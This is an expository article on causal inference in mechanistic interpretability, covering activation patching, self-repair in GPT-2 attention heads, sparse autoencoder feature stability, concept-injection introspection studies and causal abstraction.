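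In a less wasteful method, the researcher imagines a gambler who bets against each candidate value of θ. The gambler starts with $1 and, on each run, stakes part of the money on the score being above or below the candidate value. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore discard any candidate against which the gambler reaches $20. Suppose every score is 0.97 and the candidate is 0.90. With the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035, so the gambler passes $20 on run 88. The gambler reaches $20 quickly when the scores vary little, whereas Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how much they vary.

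Asiaee applied both methods to circuits for the indirect-object task. A circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method took 102 runs to certify that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler bound took 1,875.

### Knowing the odds

An evaluator may want to concentrate on the edits that cause trouble. Suppose there are ten possible edits, the stated rule makes them equally likely, and an explanation fails on one (score 0) and succeeds on the other nine (score 1). The estimand is 0.9. An evaluator who spots the failure and uses that edit half the time will see a raw average of 0.5. But the evaluator wrote the sampling program and knows the odds exactly, so each score can be multiplied by

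weight = probability under the stated rule / probability actually used.

The failing edit has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others has a weight of 0.1/0.0556 = 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9, which matches the average under the stated rule. Survey statisticians have used such inverse-probability weights since the 1950s. Asiaee's sampler follows the stated rule for a fixed share of the draws, which limits how large any weight can get.

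An economist who reweights survey data has to estimate each person's chance of treatment from the survey's recorded variables, and LaLonde's comparison groups showed how wrong the results can be. When researchers edit activations, their code sets the chance of each edit, so they can calculate the weights from known probabilities, as in a randomised trial. Concentrating on failures gave no efficiency gain in most of Asiaee's tests, and it made certifying a good explanation slower.

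The dependence on Π has larger consequences. In another experiment, Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and built a simplified version, which keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer and uses fitted equations to make up for the rest. Each test draws two images and, in both networks, replaces some of the 256 units' activations on one image with their activations on the other. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the two networks predict the same digit. It was 0.984 when each unit had a 0.1 chance of being replaced, and 0.559 when the chance was 0.5.

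Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different populations of edits, just as the local effects in the previous section applied to different populations of people. An average test replaces about 26 units at 0.1 and 128 at 0.5. Replacing 128 units probably puts the layer into a state that no image would produce. Random sampling cannot determine which population matters. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several populations, and concedes that the framework solves the estimation problem but "not the identification problem of whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure".

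The three name movers alone, without any of the heads that feed them, had a recovery of 0.964, almost as high as the 13-head circuit's 0.972. A reader who saw only the 0.964 might conclude that three heads explain the behaviour.

Controls partly help with this. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two placebos. In one, the same heads receive activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. In the other, an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit receive the real activations. The study credits the circuit only if its patch beats both placebos. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also recommends testing heads on prompts that were not used to select them. These checks rule out effects that almost any edit would produce, but they do not show what the effect of the chosen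 edit means.

### Putting a component in and taking it out

A researcher can patch in two directions. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces a component's activation with the one from the clean prompt. Noising does the reverse, inserting the activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the two measure different things, although many studies have treated them as alternative measurements of the component's importance.

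The proof needs only four runs. Say the logit differences are as follows.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model clean | 5 | 2 |
| Rest of the model corrupted | 1 | 0 |

Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row and gives 1 − 0 = 1. This is the pure indirect effect, the effect that travels through the component while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. Noising compares the runs in the top row and gives 5 − 2 = 3. The gap is the interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

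interaction = 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2.

In general, write Y with two labels, for the state of the rest of the model and the state of the component, where c means clean and k corrupted. Then

Y(c,c) − Y(c,k) = [Y(k,c) − Y(k,k)] + [Y(c,c) − Y(k,c) − Y(c,k) + Y(k,k)],

because the terms Y(k,c) and Y(k,k) cancel. The left side is the noising estimate, the first bracket is the pure indirect effect and the second is the interaction. Restoring this component to the corrupted run recovers a fifth of the behaviour, and removing it from the clean run destroys three fifths. No amount of extra data would bring the two figures together.

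Wang and colleagues' heads are real examples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured them on 1,000 pairs of prompts, again with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table labels each head by its layer and its number within the layer.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
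| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Ranking the model's 144 heads by denoising and by noising gives different results, and neither ranking recovers the circuit by itself. Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd, because the model does slightly better without it. Head 5.5 rises from nineteenth to second. It helps detect a repeated name, and restoring it to a corrupted run achieves almost nothing because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

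The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects how far the rankings diverge. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two estimates across all heads in each model.

| Task and type of corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
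| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The size of the interaction is provably at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If the corrupted prompt is almost identical to the clean one, the first two are small. If later layers only add up what they receive, the third is zero and so is the interaction.

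Using only very similar prompts makes the interaction small, but it does so by hiding part of the mechanism. When the two names are swapped, both versions still contain the repeated name, and noising would leave head 5.5 and three heads like it out of the top 26. A researcher who wants to see how the model detects repetition has to remove the repetition and then deal with the interaction.

The same theorem gives a reason to doubt a common way of validating these methods, which is to test them on models made with Tracr. Tracr compiles human-written code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the circuit that a method should find. It stores each variable of the code in its own part of the residual stream, and each later operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a component and of its bypass therefore usually add, without interacting. Vaidyanathan and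 colleagues checked 129 compiled models and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that ranks components by noising alone can look reliable on such models and still fail on GPT-2.

### Heads that compensate

Negative interactions like those of the name movers had already puzzled Wang and colleagues. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, now supplied the right name. Someone who had tested only the effect of removing the name movers would have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

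Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards it for tolerating their loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

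Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair head by head on ordinary text, using a million tokens of training data for their main model. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much a head's own term contributes to the score of the correct next token. If it contributes 0.5 but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and at times the model did better without the head.

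Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a correct token's score of 15, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%. The score becomes 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of the self-repair they saw.

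Another part of the self-repair comes from two heads in GPT-2 small, one of them head 10.7 in the table above. These heads normally lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. When the name movers are removed, the two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score by less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to them.

So a small noising effect can mean that the head contributes little, that another component compensates for its removal, that a component that was counteracting the head stops doing so, or that the scores rescale. The experiment is sound in every case, because removing the head does have a small effect. The mistake is to read that effect as the head's contribution in an unedited run. Mueller compares the problem to an old philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first.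 If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the removal test her throw made no difference.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and adding it where it is not. Denoising reveals head 9.9, but the two estimates together do not show which heads substitute for which. Among the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups, four behave much like name movers and have negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2, with an interaction close to zero, is more of a true backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to edit several heads in the same run to discover this.

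### Several treatments, one unit

Editing two heads in one run is like giving one patient two drugs. The effect of either drug may depend on the other, but every patient can still have a well-defined outcome under each of the four combinations. This dependence is not interference, as in the household of two voters, because interference occurs between units. The unit here is a run, and heads don't have outcomes of their own.

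Statisticians call this kind of experiment a factorial design. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) gives each unit one potential outcome for every combination of treatments and defines the effects as averages of these. *On finite-population Bayesian inferences for 2ᵏ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2018) makes the usual assumption that units do not interfere with one another, which still allows treatments to interact within a unit. In the example with outputs of 5, 1, 2 and 0, the two treatments are corrupting the component and corrupting the rest of the model. The component's standard factorial effect is its average effect over both states of the rest of the model, (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

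The same four runs therefore give 1, 2 and 3 as "the effect of the component". All three rest on the design alone, with no assumption about how the network computes, but they measure different things. An engineer who plans to delete the head from a working model needs the 3, and a researcher who asks what the head can do without the components it usually works with needs the 1. Reporting the interaction as well requires no further runs.

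Each additional head doubles the number of combinations. Circuits are claims about sets of heads, and the effects of single heads can be a poor guide to the effect of a set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit, by patching in their activations from the corrupted prompt, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone and less than the sum of the two effects, about 6.2. The 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

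A complete account of such dependencies would require a run for every subset of heads. The 26 heads of the circuit have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, which is feasible for a small model. All 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a million runs per second, one prompt would take around 7 × 10²⁹ years. Mueller and Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree that an exhaustive search is infeasible for models of any interest.

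Experimenters in other fields had the same problem and turned to fractional factorial designs, in which they run only a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) sets out these designs in terms of potential outcomes. Running fewer combinations makes some effects indistinguishable. Suppose a researcher tests three heads, A, B and C, and runs four of the eight combinations: all intact, only A intact, only B intact and only C intact. C is then intact exactly when A and B are either both intact or both removed. If the model does better in those runs, C may be the cause, or A and B may work best when they match. To attribute the improvement to C, the researcher has to assume that A and B do not interact. This is an assumption about how outcomes arise, so the analysis is partly model-based even though the researcher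 controlled the whole experiment.

The alternative is to draw subsets at random and estimate only an average over them. Estimating that average requires no such assumption, and Asiaee's intervals apply to it. But the average can hide the subsets that matter most. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the two logit differences. The gap between them should be small if the circuit contains everything relevant. It was small for ten subsets drawn at random and for whole classes of heads, such as the name movers. They then built subsets by repeatedly adding the head that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

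## What was changed when a concept is said to have changed

The experiments on attention heads edit objects that the network's architecture defines. Head 9.9 refers to the same part of GPT-2 small for everyone, and a researcher who patches it can list the numbers that changed. Many claims about AI models are instead about concepts, for instance that a model refuses a request because it recognises harm, or that it represents honesty. Researchers can't edit a concept directly, so they choose a vector, add it to the residual stream or remove it, and describe the result using the concept's name. They can assign the vector at random, but that doesn't show that the concept's name fits the vector.

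### Two kinds of cholesterol

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives an example in which researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know about the two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
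|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends on how it is done. A drug that does this through high HDL brings the risk to 0.1, and one that does it through high LDL brings the risk to 0.8. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall risk without treatment 0.48, so the first drug is much better than no treatment and the second is much worse. Among people whose total is medium without any drug, the risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 = 0.61, which doesn't match the risk under either drug.

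A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial used the first drug, it would correctly estimate a risk of 0.1, but its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol gives a risk of 0.8. The error is to report the result as the effect of medium cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines call setting total cholesterol to medium an ambiguous manipulation. It violates Rubin's condition that a treatment has no hidden versions, and they think the most informative answer, without further knowledge, is to give both risks.

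Whether the hidden versions of a treatment matter depends on the outcome as well as on the treatment. If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, both drugs would give the same risk, and "the effect of medium cholesterol on heart disease" would be a definite quantity despite the ambiguity. The two drugs could still differ in their effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

### Reading a concept from activations

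The simplest way to connect activations with a concept is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from them. For an activation vector a, it computes

p = σ(w·a + b),

where w·a multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, and σ turns the total into a probability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take as an example a probe that reads layer 12 of a model and predicts with 92% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative.

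The researcher chooses the texts and can randomise them, which can support the causal claim that changing the text changes layer 12. But, as with the rude requests, nobody has set the activations. To conclude that the model uses sentiment, the researcher has to assume that later layers rely on the same information as the probe. A probe can be equally accurate on two models even if only one of them uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, along with the need for carefully chosen data to define the concept.

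### Adding a direction

Steering does set the activations. The researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the edit. A common recipe for v is the mean activation on texts that have the concept minus the mean on texts that lack it. The researcher controls v, α, the layer and the positions in the text, and can draw at random which prompts get the edit. The average change in behaviour is then a design-based estimate of the effect of adding v. To describe it as the effect of the concept, one must also assume that v carries the concept and nothing else that affects the outcome.

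Suppose that only two numbers in a model's activations matter. The first, s, is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The second, t, is 1 for texts about holidays and −1 for texts about banking. The courtesy of the model's reply is

courtesy = 5 + 2s − t,

perhaps because the model learned its manners from bank letters. The researcher knows none of this and collects positive texts that all happen to be about holidays and negative texts that are all about banking. The activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that computes s + t classifies every text correctly, and so does a probe that reads only t and ignores sentiment altogether. Here are three edits that all raise the first probe's reading by 2.

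| Vector added | Change in s + t | Change in courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +4 |
| (1, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| (0, 2) | +2 | −2 |

The recipe gives v = (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), and the edit in the middle row adds half of v. A randomised experiment would estimate the effect of this edit, +1, without bias. But changing sentiment alone, by the same amount as measured by the probe, has an effect of +4. As with the cholesterol drugs, "raising the sentiment score" can refer to several treatments, and here their effects differ in sign.

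The researcher can fix this by collecting equal numbers of texts for all four combinations of sentiment and topic. The positive texts then average (1, 0) and the negative ones (−1, 0), so the recipe gives (2, 0), the top row. This factorial design separates sentiment from topic by making them independent in the inputs. It does not separate sentiment from a third property that still correlates with it, such as the use of exclamation marks. Asking a writer to turn randomly chosen texts from negative to positive would balance their original topics, but not whatever else the rewriting changes.

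Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under stated conditions, the method is mathematically guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them.

### Three questions about refusal

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which arranges causal questions as three rungs of a ladder. Their running example is refusal. In the table below, a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

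| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
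| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have produced a refusal? | This edit would have caused refusal in this run | The same edit would work on other prompts |

If y is the model's response and h its activations, the first question is how p(y | h) compares with p(y). The second is how p(y | do(h := h̃)) compares with p(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h̃. The third is how the model would respond to one particular prompt x₀ with the activations changed.

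An edit's average effect can differ from its effect on a single prompt. If an edit raises the number of refusals from 60 to 70 out of 100 harmful prompts, it may have turned 10 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 25 compliant answers into refusals and 15 refusals into compliant answers. The average is the same in both cases, so an engineer who wants to know whether the edit would have stopped yesterday's jailbreak has to look at that prompt.

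Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching usually falls short of the third rung, because a counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. This seems too strict when the edit and the run are both specified, because the researcher can observe the outcome with and without the edit, as long as any sampling uses the same random numbers. They list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as open.

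Their requirement is more compelling when the counterfactual is about a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't specify any activations. Many different vectors might count as recognition, and rerunning the model cannot settle which one to insert. In their view, steering shows only that v can be used to change behaviour. Before calling v a variable the model itself uses, they would want it to work on other kinds of text, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and ideally combine with edits elsewhere as the proposed variable should.

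### Features from a sparse autoencoder

With probes and steering directions, the researcher chooses the concept first. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round, proposing a list of features that people then name. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector x of the model as a sum of a few directions out of many. In the standard version,

f(x) = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc),

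x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first line computes how active each feature is, with many of the values zero. The second adds up the feature directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in those amounts. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations),

so the rewritten vector x̂ should be close to x and use little total activation. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name.

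The experimenter chooses the number of features, how strongly to penalise their activity, the training texts and the random seed. After training, the experimenter can also remove feature i from a run by subtracting f_i(x) times its direction. This edit is as exact as adding a steering vector. Describing it as a change to a concept assumes that the model computes with the directions that allow a sparse description, and that the feature's name describes what its direction carries.

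Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain their results in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a simple case in which the first assumption can fail. A model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate directions. A small autoencoder might find these six, and a blue square then activates two features. A larger one has room for all nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. If the two directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ for the pair and √2 × λ, about 1.41λ, for a single "blue square" feature that reproduces the vector just as well. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the model uses six directions. A researcher who names the blue square feature "square" and removes it also removes blue, so the manipulation is again ambiguous.

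Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find canonical features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To test for completeness, they added the 1,536 features of the second smallest autoencoder to the smallest, one at a time. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller autoencoder tended to make its reconstructions more accurate, which implies that they carried information it lacked.

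There were 657 such features, 43% of the 1,536. In an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*, Bussmann and Leask reported the same count for this pair but put the share of new features in larger autoencoders at about 35%. One of the 657 is active on the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder. Someone who searched only the smaller one could easily conclude that the model has no such feature.

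The second test used another autoencoder, a meta-SAE, trained on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. The decomposition also describes the geometry of the directions, which does not by itself show that GPT-2 computes with "scientist" and "German" separately.

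In reply, *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains both autoencoders together and penalises the main one for every feature that the second can easily rebuild. The resulting features are harder to break down, but the training directly optimises for that. An autoencoder that avoids "blue square" because of its penalty may be a better tool, but this does not show that its features match the model's own variables.

A feature's name can also be misleading, even when the feature looks simple. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because the autoencoder has a feature for "short" whose direction already includes the initial letter. Removing the "starts with S" feature then leaves the concept in place for that word. Barez and colleagues recommend using edits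 to check whether removing a feature removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects are limited to the concept.

### The same model with another random start

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the random seed it starts from, so they are not properties of the model alone. Researchers can assign the seed, which makes its effect easy to measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of features between autoencoders of the same size. Much of the difference may come from the type of autoencoder. Leask and colleagues used the penalty described above for GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose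 found more dependence on the seed with the widely used TopK type, which keeps only the k most active features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this more closely with 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 16,384 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Some of their results for different types follow.

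| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sharper dependence on k, with about 64% of features stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Whether a second researcher would find the same feature can therefore depend on one training parameter.

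The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the autoencoder's reconstructions, and in a separate test removed four times as many unstable ones, because those are active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less harm to the model's predictions. The explanations of unstable features also tended to concern surface details, such as word fragments or punctuation.

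Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 25%, because many pairs of directions describe a plane equally well. In statistical terms, only the plane is identified, not the directions within it. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy a region whose effective dimension is about 60% that of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features, so knowing the region narrows the possible directions only modestly.

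Stability across seeds is a useful check. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of this stability disappears when autoencoders are trained on a network with random weights, even though automatic explanations can still score well on such a network. But stability doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model, because all 96 autoencoders have the same training objective and can share a bias. If sparsity favours one "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it may do so for every seed.

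Features with similar directions do not necessarily have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how a model's output changes when researchers remove matched features from sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether the features in these pairs would also be given the same name.

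### Asking a model about an inserted vector

Researchers have also tried inserting a vector and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this method, called concept injection, because conversation alone can't distinguish a model's accurate account of its internal state from an invented one. The vector for a concept such as bread is

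v = (activations on a prompt about bread) − (activations on neutral prompts).

The researcher adds a concept vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and strength, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In control runs, the researcher asks the same questions without adding a vector.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of injections, with a false-alarm rate of about zero. Lindsey compared models at the layer and injection strength where each did best, so other settings would give lower rates. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had a fairly high false-alarm rate and no net success.

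Later results depend heavily on the prompt and on training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the vector before asking the question, so the vector can affect the answer only through what the model stored earlier in the conversation. By default, the injection made almost no difference. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to such information, the model reported 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. With a poetic document instead, the probability of a "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports 85% accuracy and no false alarms after fine-tuning a model on the task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such training may install a mechanism for this one task rather than reveal a general ability.

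The researcher decided which runs received the vector, and the control runs show how the model answers without it. A reporting rate of 20% with the vector and zero without it therefore supports the claim that adding the vector caused the reports, whatever the vector means. The claim that the model noticed a thought about bread requires more evidence about both the vector and the report.

The vector is called "bread" after the prompt that produced it, but it contains everything that distinguished that prompt from the neutral ones, which may include more than the prompt's subject. Lindsey observes that reversing the vector's sign gives a vector with no obvious meaning, although adding it is an equally precise edit.

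The model could also give the right word without detecting anything, since a vector that makes words about bread more likely could lead it to write "bread" anyway. *Introspection or entropy?*, a test on open models, therefore counts an answer only if the model first claims a detection and then names the concept. It also subtracts the rate at which the model answers "yes" when nothing has been injected. The "yes" is harder to dismiss as a side effect of the vector, because bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

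Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined separately whether a model reports an injected concept and whether it names the concept correctly. They used 821 concepts, and for a Qwen model they tried each at 15 layers and 5 strengths, or 61,575 runs. They sorted the "yes" answers by whether the model named the right concept, a wrong one or none. They argue that models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what it is, and often guess a common word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state or simply respond to an irregularity and then report it.

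If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the two parts of the answer behave like the two diseases in the cholesterol example. Many different vectors have much the same effect on whether the model answers "yes", so "an unusual vector" describes the treatment adequately for that outcome. The concept the model names should depend on the particular vector if the model can read its content, so for that outcome the description needs to specify which vector was used.

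## How many explanations fit the same interventions

A claim about one attention head or one vector leaves most of a network's computation undescribed. Some researchers make the broader claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, as Wang and colleagues did in their three-step account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name. Researchers test such a claim by editing activations, and they can choose the edits at random, as before. But they must also assume something about how the network stores the algorithm's variables, and the result of the test depends heavily on that assumption.

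### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explaining a network with such an algorithm as a kind of ordinary causal explanation, in which a good explanation answers questions about what would happen if things were different.

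Take a made-up network that receives three positive whole numbers, x, y and z, and returns (x + y) × z. Someone proposes that it adds first and then multiplies:

S = x + y, Z = z, output = S × Z.

The network has a middle layer with two activations,

h₁ = x + y + z and h₂ = x + y − z,

and its later layers compute (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which always gives the right answer. Neither activation equals S or Z, but one can recover both variables:

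S = (h₁ + h₂)/2, Z = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

These two formulas are the alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

The test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. Let the base input be (1, 2, 4), so that S is 3, Z is 4 and the output is 12. Let the source input be (2, 3, 1), so that S is 5, Z is 1 and the output is 5. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to its source value, and gets 5 × 4 = 20. To make the matching edit to the network, the researcher translates the activations from the base run, (7, −1), and the source run, (6, 4), into S and Z. The researcher then replaces the base run's S with the source run's and translates the result back into activations, (9, 1). The later layers compute (81 − 1)/4 = 20, matching the algorithm's output, whereas copying a single activation from the source run would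 not have given 20.

| Edit to the base run | h₁ | h₂ | Network's output | Algorithm's output when S is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy h₁ from the source run | 6 | −1 | 8.75 | 20 |
| Copy h₂ from the source run | 7 | 4 | 8.25 | 20 |
| Copy S by means of the map | 9 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The score for a variable is its interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs of base and source on which the outputs match) / (all pairs).

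The two inputs here form four pairs, counting the two in which an input is both base and source. The map scores 1. Treating h₁ as S scores 0.5, because the outputs match only in those two pairs, where copying an activation into its own run changes nothing. For larger sets of inputs, researchers estimate the accuracy from randomly drawn pairs. If they fixed the map beforehand, this is a randomised experiment like those on attention heads, and the same certified intervals apply.

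### Training the map

Nobody knows the map for a real network in advance, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how DAS works.

1. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy.
2. The researcher picks a family of reversible maps. The original method uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activation space without stretching it.
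3. The software draws a base input and one or more source inputs, and calculates the algorithm's answer after the swap.
4. It makes the matching swap in the network, using the current map, and records the probability p that the edited network gives to the algorithm's answer.
5. It adjusts the map, but not the network, to reduce the sum of −log p over many such draws.

In the example, the map could be a rotation by an angle θ, with the first rotated coordinate representing S. At θ = 0, this coordinate is h₁, and the swap above gives 8.75 instead of 20. Training would move θ towards 45 degrees, where the coordinate is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, a multiple of S.

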